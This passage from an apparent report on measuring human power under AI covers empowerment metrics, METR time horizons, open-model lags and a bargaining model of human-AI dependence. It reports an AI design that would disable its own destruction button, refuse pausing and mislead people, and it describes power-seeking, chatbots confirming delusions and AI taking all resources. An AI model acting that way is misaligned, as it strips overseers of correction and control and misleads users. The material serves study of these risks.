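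The illustrator may not know that she has lost any options. *Active Inference* (2026) separates objective empowerment, calculated from the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, calculated from the effects the agent believes they have. Until she hears that the other markets have closed, she has 2 bits of objective empowerment and 3 bits of subjective empowerment, and a survey of how much control people feel they have would record no change. People do notice a loss when a task makes it obvious. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people given a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more. Outside such tasks, people won't find out from experience that an option has closed if they never try to use it.

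Unreliable options count for less. A choice between two outcomes is worth 1 bit if it always takes effect, but only 0.53 bits if it produces the other outcome one time in ten.

A person's power also depends on what they know. Suppose two buttons open two doors, and each night a machine randomly chooses which button opens which door. If the assessor calculates empowerment separately for each day, the person at the buttons has 1 bit. If the assessor averages over all days first, the person has 0 bits, because each button is equally likely to open either door. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) calls the first calculation context-dependent and the second general. The context-dependent calculation suits someone who can find out the day's wiring, and the general one suits someone who can't. A company can therefore take power from its users by hiding how its system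 works, even if it leaves all their controls in place.

The measure has serious gaps. A choice of eight toothpastes is worth as many bits as a choice of eight careers. The result also depends on how finely the assessor divides the outcomes. If each of the illustrator's eight lines of work splits into ten varieties, she starts with 6.3 bits and still loses exactly one. But if the assessor splits only the four surviving lines, she goes from 44 outcomes to 40 and loses 0.14 bits. The measure also leaves out influence that a person cannot observe, such as a voter's influence on a law whose effects they never see. And channel capacity is "notoriously expensive to compute", according to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), even for simple simulated worlds.

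### POWER

Turner and colleagues brought goals into the calculation in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their measure, which they write in capitals, is the average value an agent could attain across many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, which gives every state a score and so represents one possible goal. V*(s, γ) is the total reward the agent would collect under R by following the best plan from state s. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent receives whatever it does next, and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward.

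Suppose the illustrator's next move settles her line of work for good, and that each line's value to her is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1, independent of the others. With n lines open, her POWER is the expected value of the best one, n/(n + 1), which is 0.89 for eight lines and 0.80 for four. AI has reduced her empowerment by a third but her POWER by only a tenth, because the best of four lines is usually almost as good as the best of eight. Going from two lines to one would reduce her POWER by a quarter.

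Turner and colleagues used the measure to argue that keeping options open tends to be the best plan for a wide range of goals, which is one reason to expect capable machines to seek power. The measure suits machines better than people. V* assumes a perfect planner, so a tenant with a 100-page contract has as much POWER as one with a one-page contract that allows the same things. The result also depends on which goals the assessor includes and how likely each is.

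### Metrics of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replaced the perfect planner with a fallible person. They wanted a quantity that developers could build an AI system to increase. Their metric is roughly the number of goals a person can effectively reach, given what the person knows, the mistakes they make and what everyone else is doing:

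W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over the possible goals g, each a set of states the person might want the world to be in. V(s, g) is the probability that the person attains g if they want it, discounted for delay. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so unreliable options count for less.

With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each with two possible results, gives four goals with a probability of one half each, so it is worth log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits. The illustrator's eight reliable options are worth 3 bits, as before. If a confusing app makes her fail one time in five whichever she chooses, they are worth log₂ (8 × 0.64), or 2.4 bits, although all eight are still open. Extra options can make a person weaker. Someone who picks correctly from a list of six about 60 per cent of the time has 1.1 bits, but only 0.65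 bits if the list grows to twenty and their success rate falls to about 28 per cent.

To combine people's scores, Heitzig and Potham essentially add up 2^(−W) for everyone, and a lower total is better. Two people with 1 bit each give 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If one of them loses their last choice, that person's term rises to 1, so the total stays above 1 however much the other gains. This protection is weaker in larger groups. Three people with 1 bit each give 1.5, and the total can fall almost to 1 if one loses everything while the other two become enormously powerful. Raising ξ, a parameter for inequality, makes the rule stricter. The simulation used ξ = 1, but protecting one person against unlimited gains by ten million others would require a value of about 23.

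In the small simulation, one robot and one human moved around a grid, and a locked door stood between the human and a green square. The human wanted to reach the square, but the robot did not know this and received no reward for it. Its only objective was to increase the human's power, counting every open square as a goal the human might have. Heitzig and Potham trained the robot five times from different random starting points, and each time it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour even when the robot does not know what the person wants. The simulation could not test the rule about inequality because it included only one human.

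In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) revised their formulas, derived them from explicit axioms, and worked out on paper how a machine that followed them would behave. It would commit publicly to what each command does and ask for confirmation before acting. Its behaviour is sensitive to the details of the formulas. For a patient person who errs one time in ten, the machine would ask twice under the 2025 formulas and once under the 2026 ones.

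Other consequences are less welcome. The machine would usually disable a button that destroys it, because it counts its own help as part of the person's power. It would normally leave a pause button working, but it might refuse to be paused if it expected the person to press the button often, or if the person would lose too much power without its help. Its reason to refuse grows as people come to rely on it. Heitzig and Potham also expect that inequality between individual people and AI systems could grow. A machine that does research might make discoveries that only it can understand, and so gain more from them than the person it is helping. The machine might also mislead people about how others will behave if the false belief helped them coordinate.

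Heitzig and Potham doubt that these effects are necessarily bad, since they arise only when they increase total human power as the metric measures it. But that defence depends on judging power in absolute terms. If a person goes from 3 bits to 4 while the machine goes from 3 to 10, the metric still rises, because it leaves out the machine's bits. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not study one person's ability to affect what another can do, the kind of power Dahl defined. Their predictions come from toy models and informal reasoning, so they are hypotheses about machines that nobody has yet built at scale.

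### Control and the variety of responses

An option is of little use to people if the world changes faster than they can respond. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it happens whatever anyone does. Control requires the ability to set and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and parts whose goals are compatible with those of the whole. It also requires what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, a range of responses wide enough to match the range of disturbances.

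A heating system illustrates the last condition. It lacks variety if it is too weak for a blizzard, or if it is powerful enough but checks the temperature only once a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do in practice, and argue that only effective variety keeps a system in control. A strong boiler that someone has set never to run at full power has plenty of intrinsic variety but too little effective variety.

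AI can upset the match between people's responses and their environment in two ways. It may shrink people's range of responses. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer-service chats and resolving routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for its human staff. The company cut its workforce, but service on unusual cases deteriorated, and its chief executive conceded that the cuts had gone too far and began hiring again. AI may also make the environment harder to handle. A court that can check 100 doubtful exhibits a week is in control when 60 arrive. If AI makes fakes easier to produce and the number rises to 300, the court loses control, even though its staff are as able as before and no machine has taken over any of their authority.

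Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control without AI gaining it. Empowerment and the human-power metrics could in principle detect the same loss, but only if the assessor's model of the world included the flood of fakes. At the scale of humanity, Chin and colleagues worry about uniformity, citing an estimate that three companies supplied 88 per cent of the market for businesses' access to language models by late 2025. Institutions that once made unrelated mistakes may start to make the same ones, and then have no alternative response.

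The account has no unit of measurement. Whoever sets the goal decides what "plausibly" and "reliably" mean, so two assessors can disagree about whether the court was ever in control. The account is more useful for locating a failure than for judging which of two parties has more control.

### Indicators for a whole society

Nobody can list every outcome that a country's citizens could bring about, so any practical measure has to use indirect signs. Researchers who warn of gradual disempowerment have proposed indicators for the economy, culture and politics, but each could mislead.

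| Domain | Proposed indicators | How they could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's share, separate from both labour and capital; the fraction of major company decisions that AI mainly makes; AI spending that nobody supervises | A director who approves every AI recommendation unread may still count as the decision-maker |
| Culture | The proportion of popular content that AI creates; the number and depth of relationships between people and AI; AI's ability to persuade or to create ideologies | A film that AI rendered may express its human writer's ideas, while a human author may repeat a chatbot's |
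| Politics | The complexity of legislation; AI's role in courts, policy-making and security forces; how far democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes | Laws can grow more complex for other reasons, and AI can help citizens understand them |

Most of these indicators measure how much AI does, not how much influence people have lost. The last political indicator comes closest to measuring power, because an assessor could apply Dahl's subtraction to it. Suppose a parliament passes 70 per cent of the measures that most voters support and 40 per cent of those that most voters oppose. The difference, 0.3, is a rough measure of the voters' influence. If it fell to 0.1 while elections carried on as usual, the voters would probably have lost power, though AI might not be the cause. If AI systems persuaded voters to want what the government already planned, the difference could rise, and parliament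 would appear more responsive without voters having gained influence.

The researchers acknowledge that there is often no external standard for judging how well a society serves its members. They leave open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. They recommend tracking how power in one domain carries over to another, for example through lobbying, because a stable measure of people's political influence means little if companies are learning to buy political outcomes.

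### What happens in chatbot conversations

Research on individuals is further along. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Transcripts seldom show a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of disempowerment.

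A small AI model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and summarised groups of similar conversations, so the researchers could look for patterns without exposing anyone's messages. In a severe case of potential reality distortion, for example, the chatbot might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot. In a severe case of potential action distortion, the user hands over many decisions across different parts of life. On a test set, over 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This standard is generous on a four-level scale, because a rating of "moderate" passes even when the human chose "severe".

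Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common severe type, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe types each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The rates varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of harm, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Software development made up around 40 per cent of all use.

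Signs that the harm had happened were less common, appearing in 0.048 per cent of conversations for beliefs and 0.018 per cent for actions. The researchers found no confirmed cases for value judgements. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers think all these figures are probably underestimates, because a user who regrets following advice may never come back to say so.

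A rate per conversation is a poor guide to how many people are affected. If the severe cases were spread at random, someone who had 1,000 conversations a year would have about a one-in-two chance of at least one severe case that year. If they were concentrated among a few vulnerable users, far fewer people would be affected, but much more seriously. The study examined conversations one at a time, so its data can't show which is true. It also covers only one company's chatbot in one week, and newer models may behave differently.

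Users' ratings were a poor guide to harm. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only where the harm had affected actions or value judgements, often because the user expressed regret.

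In the same sample, the potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Rates also rose within the riskier subjects, so a shift towards those subjects does not fully explain the increase. But Sharma and colleagues could not separate the effect of new models from changes in who was leaving feedback or how much users were willing to confide.

The study deliberately measures outcomes rather than capacities. Sharma and colleagues do not count losing a skill as disempowering unless the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or to live by their values. They would therefore not count the illustrator who lost four of her eight lines of work as disempowered, as long as she understood her situation and acted on her own values. They would clearly count another illustrator who gave up book covers because a chatbot had convinced her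 that her publisher was plotting against her. But all eight lines of work would still be open to her, so her empowerment would still be 3 bits.

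## Estimating the direction and speed of change

Two measurements made in the same way at different dates give a trajectory. Extending it into the future also requires assuming that whatever caused the change will continue at the same rate, which the measurements cannot prove.

### The arithmetic of shares

A party can grow quickly and still lose share, because its share depends on how fast everyone else grows too. Let O be the owners' computing and E everyone else's. The owners' share is s = O/(O + E), and the odds, s/(1 − s), are simply O/E. In logarithms,

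ln(s/(1 − s)) = ln O − ln E

When growth rates are continuously compounded, the logarithm of a quantity rises at that quantity's growth rate, so the odds grow at exactly the owners' growth rate minus everyone else's. For growth over whole years, the odds are multiplied by the owners' growth factor divided by everyone else's. If the owners' computing triples in a year while everyone else's doubles, the odds rise by a factor of 3/2.

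In the earlier example of five firms that double their fleets each year, the odds double too, from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1. Over three more years, the firms' share would rise from 50 per cent to 67, 80 and then 89 per cent. A constant difference in growth rates therefore makes the share follow an S-shaped curve, which is steepest at 50 per cent and flattens towards the top.

The same method works for the five hyperscalers' share of AI computing. By Epoch AI's estimate, their odds rose from 0.63/0.37 = 1.70 in the first quarter of 2024 to 0.71/0.29 = 2.45 seven quarters later. The yearly growth factor is (2.45/1.70)^(4/7) = 1.23, or 23 per cent a year. A share of 90 per cent means odds of 9, and

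ln(9/2.45) / ln 1.23 ≈ 6.3

so at this rate the hyperscalers would reach 90 per cent about six years after the end of 2025. A straight line through the same two shares would reach 90 per cent in four years and pass 100 per cent soon after the sixth, which is impossible.

The six-year figure illustrates the method and is not a forecast. It rests on two estimates, and small changes in either can greatly alter the result. In Epoch's other summary, the share rose from about 60 per cent to about two-thirds. If that covers the same seven quarters, the odds grew by 18 per cent a year and the share would take nine years to reach 90 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the hyperscalers will keep outgrowing everyone else by the same margin, although Nvidia's growth in early 2026 came mainly from other customers. It doesn't account for an electricity shortage or a large government programme,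 which could change either growth rate.

### METR's time horizons

No world total exists for machine performance, so researchers need a different scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled human. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. The AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the task's length t:

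P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To find the horizon for any other success rate p, METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, solves the equation for t:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours and β is 1. Its 80 per cent horizon is 16 × ¼ = 4 hours, and its 99 per cent horizon is about ten minutes. If β is 0.5, the 80 per cent horizon is only one hour. An employer who cannot check the work should therefore give little weight to the 50 per cent figure.

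Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for 16 hours. METR's professionals start each task with no knowledge of the project, much like new hires, so the horizon also does not mean that the model can do two days of an experienced employee's work.

In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes. They found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the longest horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

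A doubling time of d months can be converted to a yearly multiple, 2^(12/d), which is easier to compare with other growth rates. Doubling every seven months means growing 3.3 times a year, and doubling every 3.6 months means growing ten times. The post *METR Time Horizons* had already put growth at about tenfold a year, and forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizeable part of computing spending. The November results show no clear sign of that slowdown.

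The new rate roughly fits the earlier figure. At 3.6 months per doubling, twenty months allows 5.6 doublings, which would turn one hour into 47 hours. Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. Part of the difference is that a trend line uses many models, while this check uses only two. The tasks may explain the rest.

METR's estimates depend on the tasks it uses. METR (2026) reports in *Time Horizon 1.1* that when it enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR's November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, does not necessarily show a slowdown, because the tasks had changed again. For an exact comparison, METR would have to run the old models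 on the new tasks.

The old tasks had become too easy to separate the best models. METR had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and its estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. By May 2026 it was warning that any horizon estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

A forecast from that year shows how this uncertainty affects extrapolation. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made her predictions for 2026 in January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24, and put a 60 per cent chance on a figure between 15 and 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored about 12 hours, and in March Cotra called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), although the 95 per cent interval for the new score ran from 5.3 to 66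 hours. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to her original guess, but the tasks had changed, so this result cannot show whether her January forecast or her March reassessment was right.

The speed of the trend is more certain than the level. If METR's professionals took twice as long as real experts would, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more uncertainty in the human times. Plausible errors could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. If the percentage error grew with task length, however, the doubling time would be wrong too. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best professionals, those tasks would look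 shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for that.

Each doubling of an AI model's time horizon may not represent an equal step in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

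It is also unclear how far the trend extends beyond tidy tasks. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), from an investor's newsletter, compares extrapolated horizons with figures OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their own companies. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons, which may account for some of the gap. But if machines are improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks, METR's doubling time overstates how fast they are gaining on people in ordinary jobs.

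### Turning a gap into a lag

A difference in test scores means little to most people, so analysts often convert it into time. They take the follower's score and look up when the leader first reached it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days AI models that anyone can download trail the leading models, using an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

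Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its developer, Moonshot, released the weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since, and will until somebody releases a better open model. Lags measured on release day are therefore shorter than the lag a user typically faces. A lag in days also need not be proportional to the gap in points. Ergo is 45 points behind the leader and Kimi is 31 behind, so Ergo's gap is about one and a half times as large, but its lag is almost twice as long because the leading score rose more slowly before Fable 5.1 came out.

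Estimates of how far open models trail the frontier vary with the test and the date. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index had averaged four months, or eight points, since January. Its earlier estimate was three months and seven points. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding of six to seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

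*How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models lagged closed ones by four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten where they were private. One possible explanation is that developers of open models train more heavily on public tests. All these figures compare open models with closed models that the public can use. The owners may have better models in-house, in which case the figures understate how far behind them everyone else is.

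The gap in hours between a leader and a follower can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. If the leader's time horizon doubles every d months and the follower is L months behind, the leader's horizon is 2^(L/d) times the follower's. With d = 3.6 and L = 4, it is 2.2 times as long. The table starts from METR's 27 hours and applies the same growth rate one year back and one year forward.

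| | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year earlier | 2.7 hours | 1.2 hours | 1.4 hours |
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 12.5 hours | 14.5 hours |
| A year later | 272 hours | 126 hours | 146 hours |

In every row, the lag is four months and the ratio of the leader's horizon to the follower's is the same, but the gap in hours grows tenfold each year. If progress speeds up, the ratio grows too. When horizons doubled every seven months, a four-month lag meant a ratio of only 1.5.

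Which of these matters depends on how the model is used. Someone who wants a model to do a ten-hour job only has to wait. A year earlier neither model was likely to do it, and in November 2026 both probably would. An attacker trying to break into unpatched software also needs a model with a certain absolute level of skill, and Epoch found that the open model GLM 5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. But a company that competes with the owner of the leading model, in research or in court, faces the widening gap.

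Whether open models are catching up with closed ones depends on which estimates of growth one accepts. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted its own curves to METR's data and found that open models were 4.4 months behind and that their horizons doubled every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But if closed models' horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found for the most capable public models, the gap is slowly widening.

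An open model only three months behind the frontier is of limited use to someone who cannot get the chips to run it at scale. In work that *The Epoch Brief* summarised in June, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing three- or fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold.

### How fast institutions change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue against extrapolating from AI's capabilities to predict its effects. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects, because people have to redesign jobs, rewrite rules and learn what to trust. They also see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how well it performs on open-ended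 ones.

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 per cent. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before. None of these measures grew at a rate similar to that of time horizons, which increased about tenfold a year over the same period.

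*AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. This could happen if AI speeds up coding but not the other work a release requires. Suppose a release takes ten weeks, 3.6 of them spent writing code. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, it takes 1.3 weeks, but design, review and testing still take 6.4. The firm then releases software every 7.7 weeks instead of every ten, or 30 per cent more often.

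The argument is a strong guide to when ordinary life will change, but it is less reassuring about the balance of power, because slow adoption by everyone else can widen the owners' lead. Suppose the capability that owners can put to use doubles in a year. If everyone else's grows by 60 per cent, the odds in the owners' favour rise by a quarter. If slow adoption by hospitals, courts and small firms holds that growth to 20 per cent, the odds rise by two-thirds. This effect is limited because the owners need paying customers to fund their growth.

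Owners can also use AI to research better AI, which does not require AI to spread through society. METR examined how far this had gone at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main finding as being that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

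Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. To see how much compounding matters, suppose a laboratory used to need 12 months for each generation of models and now needs six. If that is a one-off gain, the next four generations take two years. If each generation also halves the time needed for the next, they take 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 months, or just over 11 months.

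The evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence that it will compound. Outsiders cannot fully check either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even inside a laboratory, some work is hard to automate. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If people still have to choose which research is worth doing, their judgement could limit the laboratory's pace, much as testing and review do in a software firm. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence.

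### A checklist for a claimed trend

- Find the growth rate of the other parties. Hyperscalers have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but that alone cannot show whether their share of computing has risen.
- Check whether the tasks, definitions or weights changed between measurements. If they did, look for something measured under both versions, such as an old model on the new tasks.
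- Move each figure to the edge of its plausible range. If the hyperscalers' share really rose from 61 to 73 per cent, they would reach 90 per cent in about four years. If it rose from 65 to 69, they would need more than 13.
- Repeat the calculation from a different starting date. A trend that disappears when one early or late point is left out is weak evidence.
- Say whether the gap is in points, hours, months or multiples, and choose the unit that fits the decision. A hospital waiting for a cheap diagnostic model can plan around a lag in months, while a firm bidding against the owner of a better model needs to know the ratio.
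- Work out what the trend implies a few years ahead. At ten times a year, a 27-hour horizon becomes 27,000 hours in three years, or more than 13 years of full-time work. METR could not pay people to attempt tasks of that length, so the trend would become impossible to measure in this way long before then.
- Write down in advance what would count against the trend. If the hyperscalers' odds keep growing by 23 per cent a year, their share at the end of 2026 should be about 75 per cent. A figure below 71 would mean that the direction had reversed.

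## Working out who depends on whom

A much less capable party can still do well as long as the stronger side needs something from it. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, live inside hosts that control them and survive because the hosts need what they do. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to meet that need and then lost its mitochondria. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models the conditions under which the same thing could happen to people who rely on AI needing them.

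### The baseline and the disagreement point

Suppose a village grows 100 tonnes of grain a year. A company builds a data centre nearby and wants the villagers to maintain it. If the two sides can't agree, the company will buy the local water rights for cooling, and the harvest will fall to 40 tonnes. The village's baseline, what it had before the company came, is 100 tonnes, but its disagreement point, what it is left with if bargaining fails, is 40 tonnes.

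Bargaining theory predicts that each side will get its disagreement point plus part of the gain from agreeing. The baseline doesn't affect the result. Suppose the village would get 40 tonnes a year without an agreement, and an agreement would add 100 tonnes a year to the two sides' combined total. If they split the gain equally, the village gets 40 + 50 = 90 tonnes. If the company is the tougher bargainer and takes 80 per cent of the gain, the village gets 40 + 20 = 60 tonnes. The village is right to accept either deal, but it would have been better off if the company had never come.

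If the company later buys robots that can do most of the maintenance, the gain from agreeing may shrink to 20 tonnes. The village then gets at most 60 tonnes, however well it bargains.

### The parts of the model

In Mohseni's model, people and AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share x and the AI gets 1 − x. The AI's "goals" summarize what it reliably does and imply nothing about its inner life. If AI remains a tool, the people who control it take its place in the model, and the same formulas apply to owners and everyone else.

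People's payoff is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

where s is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, s was 1 and people had everything, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1) = 0.63. If AI raises s to 10, a tenth of the resources gives them the same payoff, because 10 × 0.1 = 1. Call this break-even share h. It is 1/s, so it shrinks as AI makes people more productive.

Six other quantities describe the relationship.

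| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| κ | Capability | What the AI achieves towards its own goal with each unit of resources |
| θ | Independence | The fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without people; its dependence is 1 − θ |
| γ | Cost to the AI | What people can make the AI lose if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its full output |
| δ | Cost to people | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that people lose if bargaining fails |
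| p | Bargaining power | The AI's advantages in patience, speed and ability to commit |
| α | Alignment | The weight the AI gives to people's payoff, from 0 (none) to 1 (nothing else matters to it) |

The agreement is the division that maximises

(people's gain)^(1 − p) × (the AI's gain)^p

where each side measures its gain from its disagreement point. In the village, where both sides count their gains in tonnes, p = 0.8 gives the company 80 per cent.

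### When being needed is enough

Suppose the AI gives people's welfare no weight, so α = 0. If it cooperates with people and leaves them a share x, it produces κ(1 − x). If it takes everything and works alone, it produces κθ. Cooperation is better for the AI only if

κ(1 − x) > κθ, or x < 1 − θ

People do better than before AI only if x is greater than h. Both sides can therefore come out ahead only if

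θ < 1 − h

When AI makes resources ten times as productive, h is 0.1, so independence must be below 0.9. Capability has cancelled out. An AI that became a thousand times as capable but stayed equally dependent would be willing to give up the same share. (People also need some minimum share to keep working and to maintain their institutions. If that is larger than h, it takes the place of h in the condition.)

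The ability to do damage can also give people leverage. If they can make the AI lose a fraction γ of its output, the largest share it will concede rises to 1 − θ + γ. At full independence the condition becomes γ > h, so in the example people must be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce. If AI has made them less productive, they must be able to destroy even more.

| Independence | Largest share the AI would concede if people could do no damage | Damage needed to secure the old payoff, s = 10 | Damage needed to secure the old payoff, s = 3 |
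|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | None | None |
| 0.8 | 20% | None | Over 13% of output |
| 0.95 | 5% | Over 5% of output | Over 28% of output |
| 1 | 0% | Over 10% of output | Over 33% of output |

A fixed ability to do damage matters less as the AI's output grows. Sabotage that destroys ten units of output removes a fifth of the total if the AI produces 50 units, but only a hundredth if it produces 1,000. A relationship that rests only on such threats is also not mutually beneficial, since the AI would do better if people did not exist.

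If the condition holds, a good deal is possible but not guaranteed. An AI with overwhelming bargaining power will give people just enough to keep them working or to match their disagreement point, whichever is more. Suppose s is 10, people need a twentieth of the resources to keep working, and a breakdown in bargaining would leave them with half of their old payoff. They would get the twentieth, which produces half as much as they had before AI, even if the AI could do nothing without them.

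To see how often this matters, Mohseni ran the model with 16,384 combinations of values. A deal that benefited both sides existed in 62 per cent of them, but without any alignment, people ended up better off in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities. In a separate example, s was 3 and the AI steadily gained independence and bargaining power. People fell below their baseline when independence was about 0.34, although a good deal remained possible until independence reached 0.67.

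Today's AI systems would soon stop if people stopped supplying electricity, chips and repairs, so they depend almost entirely on humanity as a whole. Mohseni expects that dependence to end if AI can do all human work and robots can run the whole supply chain for computing. It may never end if new tasks that need people keep appearing. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still requires people, because a rise in capability alone does not show whether AI depends on people less.

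### How much alignment would be needed

A fully independent AI that people cannot damage will leave them a break-even share only if it gives their welfare some weight. Giving up that share costs it κh of its own goal and gives people a payoff of 0.63. The AI must value the second more than the first:

α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × κh

which rearranges to

α > κh / (κh + 0.63)

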